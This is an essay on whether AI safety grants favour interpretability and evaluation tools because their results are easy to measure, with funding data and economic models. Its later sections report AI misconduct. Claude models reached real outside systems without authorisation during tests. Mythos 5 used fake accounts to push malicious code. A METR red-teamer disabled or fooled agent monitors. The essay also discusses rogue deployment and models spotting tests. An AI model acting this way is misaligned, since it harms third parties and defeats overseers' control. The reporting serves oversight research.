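# Whether AI safety infrastructure funding favours interpretability and evaluation tools because their results are easy to measure

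## What AI safety research tools are, who pays for them, and what makes one easy to specify

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether people misuse it or a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Much of the work depends on research infrastructure, the resources that one team builds and many others use. These include software, datasets, test environments, computing time, and pools of people willing to take part in experiments. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for this infrastructure, often through grants.

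Some researchers think this money goes too readily to two kinds of tool. Interpretability tools help explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and evaluation tools test what a model can do or tends to do. These researchers argue that a funder can easily check whether software runs or a set of tests exists, so these projects win grants that should have gone to work that is harder to describe. Defenders of the funding reply that the tools deserved the money, or that any imbalance has other causes. The two sides also disagree about displacement, which occurs when one research agenda gains money or effort that another loses. A new grant for a software library displaces nothing if the funder would otherwise have kept the money.

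### The tools themselves

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it picks the next word. Most machine-learning software is designed for training models and offers little help with inspecting activations partway through. Interpretability libraries are designed for this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, describes TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda originally developed. It lets researchers save, change, delete or replace activations while the model is running. In a typical experiment, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is", saves the activations at one layer, and pastes them into a second run that asks about Italy. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that layer carries information about the country.

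A feature dictionary is a published list of patterns in a model's internal activity, each tied to a concept such as a city or a mistake in computer code. Researchers usually make one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a layer in which few units are active at once, as *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) explains. In symbols, it rewrites an activation x as

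x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where n can run to many thousands and nearly all the weights f are zero for any given text. Each d is one entry in the dictionary. To label it, researchers read the passages on which its weight is highest and look for what they share. Google DeepMind published a large collection of such autoencoders, Gemma Scope, for its Gemma 2 models in 2024.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions. The model passes an exercise if it finds a hidden string of text, often by breaking into a deliberately insecure program. The philanthropy Coefficient Giving supported Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, and evaluators now use it to check leading models for cybersecurity risks before release. Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025)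 counts the benchmark among the philanthropy's successes.

An evaluation harness is software that runs a benchmark's tasks. It sends each task to the model, lets the model use tools such as a command line inside a sealed-off computer, applies the scoring rule and keeps a log. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives away a harness called Inspect, so a group that invents a new benchmark needs to write only the tasks and the scoring.

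Shared computing is also infrastructure. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 still studied weak models, which score under 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They suspected that cost and engineering difficulty were part of the reason. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes a terabyte of graphics-processor memory spread over many devices. They built a library, NNsight, and a service, NDIF, that keeps large models loaded and runs many researchers' experiments on the same copy.

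### What the other agendas would need

The complaint about funding concerns four other agendas. One is agent foundations, mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, beliefs and decisions are in an idealised agent. Its researchers need little computing power. Shared infrastructure for them would mostly mean paid time, workshops, well-written lists of open problems, and perhaps a common library of definitions and proofs that a computer can check. ILIAD, an organisation that funds foundational alignment research, offers some of this. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's funders, it can provide research advice or introductions to collaborators as well as money.

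Multi-agent research needs simulated or real environments where several AI agents interact and researchers can study their joint behaviour. A shared environment would include a simulator, a set of scenarios and records of what the agents did. One example is GlossoGen, an open-source platform for studying the languages that AI agents evolve to communicate with each other. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, launched it in September 2026.

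Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. To test such a method, a team needs human judges, sometimes experts, and questions that the judges cannot answer unaided but whose answers the experimenters know. With a shared participant pool, each team would not have to recruit its own judges. Mercor, which runs a platform for hiring experts, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026 that can pay for some of the experts' time, according to Manifund.

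Governance tooling means software, hardware and data used to monitor, audit or verify compliance with AI rules and agreements. Coefficient Giving has supported Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which compiles data on AI investment and semiconductors. It has also supported think-tank research into enforcement mechanisms built into chips.

Some of these projects, such as the GlossoGen software and a dataset on semiconductors, are no harder to describe in a grant application than an interpretability library. How easily a funder can specify a project depends more on the project than on its research agenda, and any fair test of the complaint has to allow for that.

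### Two meanings of "legibility"

The political scientist James C. Scott popularised the term "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book about how governments make societies easier to administer. Family names, censuses, uniform languages and standard units of measurement let a distant official see who lives where and what they owe. Scott argued that this legibility could do damage, because simple schemes drive out local variety and expertise. In one of the book's cases, German foresters who wanted a predictable supply of timber replaced mixed woods with rows of a single species. The first crop did well, but the next grew poorly on the worn-out soil.

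A grant's legibility is how easily an outsider can see what it will produce and check that it did. Legibility is not a problem in itself, since most funders have to account for their money. Legibility bias means giving a project more money than its expected value justifies because its results are easy to specify and check. Suppose a funder scores each project as V + bL, where V is expected value per dollar and L is legibility. An unbiased funder has b = 0. If b is above zero, a more legible project can outscore one with higher expected value per dollar.

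A grant's legibility (L) can legitimately affect its value (V). If nobody can tell that a grantee is stuck, the funder can't redirect the grant, which lowers its expected value. Because outsiders can't observe V, they can't tell whether a funder with many legible grants is biased or is estimating V well.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, uses "legible" in a different sense. Dai calls a safety problem legible when company leaders and policymakers can see that it is unsolved, and so will probably delay deploying an AI until someone solves it. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may be worth little or even do harm, because solving them brings deployment forward while obscure problems stay open. On this view, making an obscure problem visible is almost as good as solving it. Readers pushed back in the comments, including one who doubted that leaders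 delay deployment even when problems are legible, and suggested that legibility might correspond fairly well to real importance.

Dai discusses which problems are legible to the people who decide on deployment, while the funding argument is about which projects are legible to grantmakers. These don't always match. Any minister can understand that people may be unable to check an AI's work, yet a study of how well they check it may be very hard to specify in advance. A team could also write an easily checkable benchmark for a problem no minister has heard of. Dai does connect the two, suggesting that problems illegible to leaders are also more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, and therefore neglected. That may well be right, but Dai offers no grant data to support it.

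### Two imagined applications

Suppose two teams answer the same request for proposals, a funder's public call that lists the topics it will pay for and its rules for choosing among applicants. One team wants to build an interpretability library. The other wants to test whether non-specialists judge expert-level answers better when an AI assistant debates those answers with them.

The library team can base its promises on existing software. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library with one set of commands for more than 50 model variants from 16 architecture families. Whenever a user loads a model, the library automatically tests whether the outputs have the expected shape, whether an intervention changes the output, and whether the attention probabilities, which set how much weight the model gives each word of its input, add up to one. The tests come with the package, so a grantmaker could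 hire a student for an afternoon to run them.

The oversight team has a harder time, because its costs depend on its findings. Say untrained judges working alone are right 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each of two groups, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and each person judges one answer. If the assistant lifts accuracy to 70%, that comes to about 350 people a group. If it lifts accuracy only to 65%, the number is about 1,470. At $100 a person the bill is some $71,000 in one case and $293,000 in the other, and the team can't know which it faces until it has run at least part of the study. Nor does it yet know which questions are hard enough, or whether participants will understand the interface.

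| | Library | Oversight study |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 50 named model variants, one set of commands | One question; tasks, participants and interface to settle after a pilot |
| Milestones | 15 variants by month 3, all 50 by month 9, manual by month 12 | Pilot by month 4; later dates depend on it |
| Cost | Two engineers for a year | $71,000 to $293,000 for participants, more if the effect is smaller still |
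| Proof of completion | Tests pass on every named model | A write-up, which may find no effect |

Neither column is a good measure of what the work is worth. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and warns that they may miss subtle bugs. A library can also pass every test and still have no users, or it can break later. An update to Hugging Face's model software, which many researchers rely on, changed the form in which some models returned their activations, causing silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Dumas's tests caught the change on the first day, but someone still has to fix such problems, and a twelve-month grant doesn't pay for maintenance after it ends.

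The study might find no effect, which could save other teams years of work on a useless method. The researchers could also make it easier to fund by asking for money for the pilot alone, at a fixed price. Some apparent illegibility depends on how applicants divide up their work and whether funders will pay in stages.

### Who pays

A few philanthropies supply most of the grant money that Manifund tracks. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund's figures for the six largest funders, as of November 1, 2026, are these:

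| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own public statements |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | An upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | A job advertisement |
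| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Grants recommended in its main round |

Including the smaller funders, the bulletin's 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, and Coefficient accounts for 72% of it. Its share falls to about 54% in the figures expected for 2026. These shares are rough because funders give to one another, so some money is counted twice. Even so, the habits of Coefficient's grantmakers could explain much of any pattern in the funding.

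Many of the numbers are the compiler's best guesses. The $409 million is the sum of two public grant lists, while Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million the year before. The public lists also omit some large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. These omissions are a problem for anyone who relies on itemised grants, which are recorded payments of a stated sum to a stated recipient.

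The OpenAI Foundation's figure is even less certain. Wojciech Zaremba, the head of its AI resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. But that programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models, and by November the Foundation had not published a list of recipients. The sums in the table cover safety work of every kind, including salaries, training courses and policy groups, and Manifund does not separate out shared tools or divide the money by agenda.

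Governments pay as well. In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a research fund under its AI Security Institute, with over £15 million. Manifund now puts the fund at over £27 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million over one year for work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance.

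AI companies give both money and computing resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters of its fund, alongside several philanthropies. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of computing over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, as The News International reported in *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Donated computing suits researchers who already know what they want to run, but is of little use to a team that has to recruit and pay 3,000 human judges.

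## The case that measurable deliverables draw money away from other needs

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers similarly pick problems they can make progress on, and he doubts that those are the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

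His explanation starts with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have computer science degrees from mid-tier universities and each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on show something false. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge. He produces "toy but tangible outputs" and keeps working on debate.

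Wentworth writes that if Alice had persisted, funders might have noticed, correctly, that she had produced nothing, and stopped paying her when her grant ran out. Bob has something to show, so "he keeps going and funders keep funding him". It is easy to see that Bob is making progress on something, but hard to measure how much his work helps humanity survive. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left in it are working on easy things.

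The effect could be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fund pays 50 people to work on easy problems and 50 to work on hard ones, and each year 80% of those on easy problems stay, compared with 40% of those on hard ones. After three years, about 26 people are still working on easy problems and 3 on hard ones. The fund divided its first grants equally, so anyone who checked only that round would find no preference. Each later refusal to renew may also have been sensible, since the applicant had no results to show.

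Wentworth doesn't claim that this kind of selection proves the field has gone wrong. It favours easy work whether or not that work is valuable, and he says that under his model "it's totally possible that the easy things are the right things". He assumes in the essay that the field is neglecting its most important problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also apologises to the researchers he describes and admits that he is being unfair to them.

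The example does not fit the complaint about tools neatly. Bob works on debate, a method of scalable oversight, and Alice leaves her hard problem for governance, yet people who think tools get too much money say both oversight and governance lose out. Wentworth is contrasting easy problems with hard ones, and most agendas contain some of each. A small debate experiment can give a result within months, while a study with thousands of human judges may not. Wentworth's essay most clearly supports the case for agent foundations, where a researcher can work for a year, understand the problem much better and still have nothing to publish.

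Wentworth thinks money is only part of the problem. He says many newcomers shy away from a hard problem within seconds of meeting it, then find reasons to do something easier. He blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The clubs bring in mostly undergraduates, and he would rather recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and give them venues of their own. A funder could pay for such venues as infrastructure. But if he is right about the recruits, extra grants for hard problems would mostly fund more people who turn to easier ones.

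### Problems that funders can't see

In Wentworth's example, funders know what Alice is working on and only have trouble judging her results. In Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, funders may share company leaders' blind spots and never notice a problem at all. An extra researcher is usually more valuable on a neglected problem, as long as it is no harder to make progress on than the alternatives.

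When readers asked for examples, Dai responded with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of earlier posts and comments. The problems listed include AIs manipulating people, whether or not anyone intends it, and the risk that power granted by AI, for instance over future space colonies, will corrupt human values. Dai names funders among the people who may still need to understand these problems, and feels somewhat hopeless about getting through to everyone. A team could write a benchmark for manipulation without much difficulty, but it is harder to say what anyone would build to address the corruption of values by power.

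One commenter, who had given up a good deal of income to work on neglected problems, agreed that legible problems get more funding. The commenter added that illegible problems are difficult for funders because outsiders can't tell who is making progress and who is wasting time. Another reader suspected that many entries on any such list would turn out to be "neglected for good reason". A fund that wanted to correct for its blind spots would need a way to identify the important problems, and Dai doesn't offer one.

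Much of the argument in the comments was about Dai's other claim, that solving legible problems can do harm by bringing deployment forward. That claim relies on what one sceptical commenter called "the halt assumption", that leaders will hold an AI back while they can see an unsolved problem. The commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Another commenter expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if it had a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. A third thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down over a poor model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

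Dai replied that the argument needs only some problems to hold up deployment and can be restated for those alone. Dai suggested that, for most AI companies, these problems include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on demand. Another reader added that current releases aren't very dangerous, so a company's readiness to ship them is little evidence of what it would do with a dangerous one. Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the claim to work on problems that would delay a release, and nobody in the discussion tried to estimate how much safety work that is.

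If the sceptics are right that company leaders ignore problems they can see, a grant for a safety tool doesn't bring deployment forward, and Dai's argument that such grants do harm fails. But showing leaders a hidden problem would then achieve less too, which weakens the case for the work Dai prefers. The claim that funders neglect some problems doesn't depend on how company leaders behave.

Dai's argument is hard to use against evaluation tools. A benchmark can make an obscure problem visible without solving it, and making such problems visible is the work Dai most wants done. A commenter gave the example of jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its rules. If defences against it keep failing, published results could support more cautious policy. By that reasoning, a test for a danger that few people had noticed would be a much better grant than a tenth benchmark for a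 familiar one.

A different defence of interpretability is that some less legible problems have more legible ones as prerequisites, so work on today's models builds the knowledge and skill for harder questions later. Dai attributes this view to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. One Manifund grantee gave a similar reason for changing direction. The grantee had written a library for training sparse autoencoders on small language models, and had started training them to study "ontology identification", which roughly means matching the concepts inside a model to the concepts people use. The grantee considered this a prerequisite for reasoning well about goals and agency in neural networks. Someone counting grants by agenda would record this as a researcher moving to interpretability, even though the grantee's long-term questions were close to those of agent foundations.

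### How one tool grant leads to the next

Wentworth's and Dai's arguments suggest how tool funding could lead to more of it, though neither writes about infrastructure in particular. Once a team releases a tool, a funder can count its users. Some users publish papers that cite the tool, and teachers build courses around it. Students from those courses then apply for grants to do the same kind of work. When the tool needs a new version, its maker can point to the users, papers, courses and grant applicants.

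A 2025 funding request on the grants platform Manifund shows several of these steps. Bryce Meyer, who maintains the interpretability library TransformerLens, asked for $13,000 to let it load new models without someone having to reimplement each one. The money would cover two months of work by two people, and up to $30,000 would keep the library going through 2025. A supporter noted that more than 500 public code repositories relied on it, including some from Meta and the evaluation group METR. Callum McDougall called it "invaluable" to the creation of ARENA, a course that trains engineers for alignment work. Neel Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the two months, citing the library's popularity and how often he had heard complaints about the problem. Nanda disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit.

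ARENA has also received grants, including one of about $1.04 million that Coefficient Giving recommended in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. In a call for applicants, Nanda reported having mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and said that seven past trainees now did interpretability research at leading AI companies. In the documentation for TransformerLens, Nanda explains that he wanted to keep the gap between an idea and its result as small as possible, so that research could "feel like play". Interpretability therefore offers an appealing alternative to anyone inclined to avoid Wentworth's hard problems.

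It is less clear how many people take that route. At MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, the largest track is for experiments on real models. It includes scalable oversight as well as interpretability and evaluations, so its size doesn't show whether tools have drawn people away from oversight. MATS also has a theory track, which covers agent foundations. Someone would have to compare similar topics with and without a new tool to learn whether tools draw research away from other topics.

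A count of 500 repositories is also a good reason to repair a library. Meyer's new version, still in beta at the last update, can in principle handle almost 5,000 models, up from 200. Bias becomes a risk when a funder compares a project that has such figures with one that can't produce them. A workshop on agent foundations, for example, has no download count, and its most useful result may be that two people give up a false belief.

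Neuronpedia's early funding comes closer to legibility bias. The website now hosts feature dictionaries for researchers to search and test, but in 2023 it was a game in which players wrote explanations of what individual units in a neural network did. Austin Chen of Manifund gave it $2,500. In comments on Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen explained that web apps were among the things Chen felt most confident evaluating, and that this one was polished and already worked. Chen had no strong sense of whether the game would catch on and "an even weaker sense" of whether it would help technical AI safety. Chen invited colleagues who knew the subject to comment.

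The grant turned out well, though the game didn't last. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's, but the game served only one part of a narrow research question. Neuronpedia dropped it in early 2024 to concentrate on tools for researchers. Its founder, Johnny Lin, then sought $250,000 for a year's work. The proposed milestones included two technical notes, each with three case studies of how the site had sped up research, so evidence of use had itself become a deliverable. Several other funders have since given money, and Chen now describes the original grant as one of the most prescient Chen has made. Perhaps Chen showed legibility bias and got lucky, or perhaps the quality of the website, which Chen could judge, was a reasonable guide to what its maker could do next.

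A successful tool can help both its developers and its funder raise more money. In an appeal for money for its 2026 grants, Manifund lists Neuronpedia among its best early bets and says that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's software. The list also includes WMDP, a benchmark of about 3,600 questions that tests models for dangerous knowledge about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Manifund's $190,000 paid for consultants to develop the questions.

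But the top grant on the list, $143,000 in 2023, went to Timaeus, a research organisation that later merged with Resolution. Resolution's $160 million is the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made, and Resolution plans to spend it on rigorous experiments and on alignment theory partly automated with AI. Manifund treats its original grant like an early stake in a company and calculates that the stake would have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. That figure measures how much later funders gave, not how much the work improved safety. It does suggest that an organisation can attract repeated funding without a popular tool. Early support brings more support, and the later money then becomes evidence that the early money was well spent. Manifund says of its public grant write-ups that early comments from two of its grantmakers probably helped Timaeus raise more elsewhere.

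### The multitask model

Economists have formalised the worry about measurable results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer (the principal) who wants a worker (the agent) to do several tasks. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Tests can measure basic skills, but they measure curiosity and creative thinking poorly. A bonus for high scores may therefore make the teacher work harder at basic skills and neglect the rest.

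In the model, the agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. If the measurement is exact, and the agent does at least some of the unmeasured work out of interest or conscience, the best bonus rate is

a = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is what the principal gains from a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ is the gain from a little more on the unmeasured one. The number k is how much unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. Say an extra hour is worth $100 on either task, and every hour added to the measured task takes 48 minutes from the other, so that k is 0.8. The best bonus is then $20 an hour, a fifth of what the measured work is worth. It falls further if the measurement is noisy and the agent dislikes risk.

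Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive, because they also want care and attention to detail, which they can't measure. In their model, a job done without any care is worthless, and time spent on speed leaves less for care. Any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all effort into speed. With a fixed fee, the builder is still willing to do a certain amount of work and has no reason to resist dividing it between speed and care as the homeowner wishes.

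A researcher whose next grant depends on visible output is like the teacher on a bonus. Suppose she could spend the year on a software library or on an open-ended question about what goals are. She may choose the library even if she and her funder both think the question matters more. A fixed salary for several years would remove that pressure, but the funder would find it harder to notice if she got stuck.

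Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer does best to give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A funder could likewise pay a software team by milestones and put a theorist on a salary. Trouble is more likely when one small group has to do both kinds of work under the same renewal test. Even with separate contracts, the funder still has to decide how to split money between software and theory, and the model doesn't cover that decision. It describes how an agent responds to a contract, while the complaint about infrastructure is mainly about how funders divide their budgets.

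### What a lopsided split costs

In a simple example, a fund divides 10 units of money between measurable tools, m, and other needs, h. The true value of what it buys is √m + √h, so each further unit spent on either one adds less than the last. The fund does best when it spends 5 units on each, because one more unit would then add the same amount to either. The total value is about 4.47.

A funder who sees the full value of the tools but credits only a fraction w of the value of everything else maximises √m + w√h, which gives h = w²m. If w is a half, the funder spends four times as much on tools as on everything else, 8 against 2. The true value of that split is 4.24, about 5% less than the best split. If w is a quarter, the funder spends about 9.4 on tools and 0.6 on everything else, and the loss is about 14%. Even spending everything on tools would lose only 29%.

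So a lopsided split may reduce the total surprisingly little. Near the best division, moving a unit from one side to the other hardly changes the total, because the gain on one side nearly offsets the loss on the other. The loss looks larger in money, however. An unbiased funder could get the same 4.24 from nine units, so choosing 8/2 is like wasting a tenth of the budget, and choosing 9.4/0.6 is like wasting about a quarter.

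The result also depends on tools and other work being useful separately. Wentworth thinks the hard problems are bottlenecks, which suggests a different formula. If the value were √(m × h), neither kind of work would be worth anything without the other, and the same splits would do far more damage:

| Split between tools and other needs | √m + √h | √(m × h) | 2√m + √h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 4.47 | 5.00 | 6.71 |
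| 8/2 | 4.24 | 4.00 | 7.07 |
| 9.4/0.6 | 3.83 | 2.35 | 6.90 |

In the bottleneck case, an 8/2 split loses 20% and a 9.4/0.6 split loses 53%. Two people who agree on how biased the funders are could still disagree about whether the bias matters much, if only one of them thinks good tools can make up for missing theory.

The last column assumes that a given amount spent on measurable tools really is worth twice as much. The true value is then 2√m + √h, and 8/2 is the best split. Moving this fund to 5/5 for the sake of balance would reduce its value by about 5%, the same proportion lost to bias in the original example. The two funds would have identical grant records, so the split alone can't prove bias.

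## The case that the tools earned their funding, or that the imbalance has other causes

Defenders of the current grants could accept all of that arithmetic and argue that real funders resemble the one for whom 8/2 was the best split, because tools are worth more per dollar than the alternatives. Others agree that tools get too much money but doubt that ease of checking is the reason. They point to other causes, such as a lack of applicants or the needs of governments and AI companies.

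### Saved work and visible failures

Shared software is worth funding if it saves many teams the same work. The imagined library in the earlier example needed two engineers for a year, or 24 months of labour. If each team that adopts it would otherwise have spent a month writing similar code, the library saves as much labour as it took to build once 24 teams have adopted it, and later users add little work beyond maintenance. No single team has much reason to build it, because most of the benefit goes to others, so it makes sense for a funder to pay for it.

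Only teams that would have written the code anyway count towards the 24. A student who takes up interpretability because the library exists hasn't saved a month, though their research may still be valuable.

Evaluation software can spread in the same way. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes Hawk, the group's platform for running very large numbers of tests in the cloud. METR made it open source, and its users include at least one government unit. Without Hawk, some of those users would presumably have had to build something like it.

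But a shared pool of human judges would also save each oversight team a lot of recruiting, so the argument that shared tools save work supports funding infrastructure in general. To justify the present split, defenders would also have to argue that more teams need interpretability and evaluation tools than need the alternatives. The number of teams working on an agenda depends partly on who received grants in the past.

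A second argument is that software failures are easy to see. Dumas's tests for nnterp caught a damaging update on the first day, whereas a mistaken assumption in a theory of agency can survive for years. Some researchers who favour theory agree that turning their own ideas into experiments is one of the better protections against self-deception. In the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, one reader complained that people who avoid practical work for fear of making AI more capable tend to produce useless ideas, because they don't know what anyone could implement. Another disagreed with the dismissal of agent foundations, and thought that studying agents mattered more than ever now that language models can behave like many different agents.

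Some software failures are much harder to notice than a crash. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the models online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company found transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth case from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

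The same partner had built the tests in all four cases. When many tests come from one supplier or run on one harness, a single mistake can affect all of them and go unnoticed for months. Visible failure is a real advantage of software, but a funder benefits from it only if someone checks for the failures that produce no error message.

### Whether test results lead to action

In November 2024 Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), answered a critic who thought too much of its technical safety money went to evaluations. The critic worried that evaluations would give people an excellent understanding of how and when dangerous systems emerge, but wouldn't stop anyone from building them or lead to any action.

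Nadeau corrected the grant totals but agreed with much of the criticism, and accepted that evaluations don't create new ways to make AI safer. But people can learn from them what a model can do and how quickly capabilities are growing. Nadeau thought this could make people willing to put more effort into safeguards, including ones that cost money or take a lot of work. On this view, a benchmark can be worth more than a new safety technique that no company will pay for.

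This was a claim about what could plausibly happen, and it depends on three steps. The test has to measure something real, the people in charge have to believe the result, and they have to respond with a safeguard that works. A funder who thinks each step has an even chance should expect one test in eight to succeed. A grant with those odds could still be very good if the safeguard matters enough.

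Events since then give Nadeau some support. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Campaigners soon used the findings. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article arguing for new legislation, presented METR's call for regular outside assessment as a good model for what Congress should require. METR carries out such assessments, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the example shows how test results can enter a political argument.

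Companies have changed their behaviour too. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Some incidents of that kind happened during evaluations. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) describes one in which Claude Mythos 5, while being tested by the UK AI Security Institute, used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code.

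Benchmarks probably don't deserve credit for the slowdown. In these incidents, models accidentally affected real people and systems, which is very different from scoring badly on a planned test. Neither company stopped building more capable models, either. The critic was too pessimistic to think that nobody would act, but the worry that evaluations don't prevent dangerous systems still stands.

The details of METR's work also complicate the defence. To judge what the agents could do, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, such as trying to hack METR's infrastructure. To judge whether the agents would attempt harm, it relied more on real incidents and on cheating during its tests. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks, which are meant to measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

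METR also placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately.

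It would be difficult to write milestones for that exercise, because nobody could have promised in advance which monitors would fail, or that any would. If investigations like this are the best evidence that evaluations deserve their funding, they don't show that funders are right to prefer evaluations with easily specified results.

### What evaluators still lack

Another reason to keep funding evaluation is that it isn't yet good enough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined, for METR, Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned aims as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

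They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume. If they are right, the field needs much better evaluations before models become capable enough to do serious damage. But better evaluations alone won't make those models safe, so the review also supports spending on alignment and oversight methods.

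Cotra takes a similar view of the evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment benchmarks. She says the field needs far more and better evidence about the risk, and that checking companies' existing claims won't supply it because many are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra works at METR, so she has an interest in the matter, but she has also seen the problem from the funder's side because she used to run technical safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy.

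A philanthropist can pay for more evaluators, but can't make a company show them its models or let them publish what they find. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company had the right to veto their review, though it made no redactions. METR got much more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

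Money might help more with the problem of models recognising tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice they are being tested more often than the company believes. Newer models behaved better in the tests where Mythos 5 had used fake accounts, but XenoSpectrum reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree over whether this was because of better training or because the models had realised they were being tested. Repeating the same test wouldn't settle the question. Researchers would need a more realistic test, or a way to detect a model's suspicion from its internal activity, which is a reasonable argument for funding interpretability as well.

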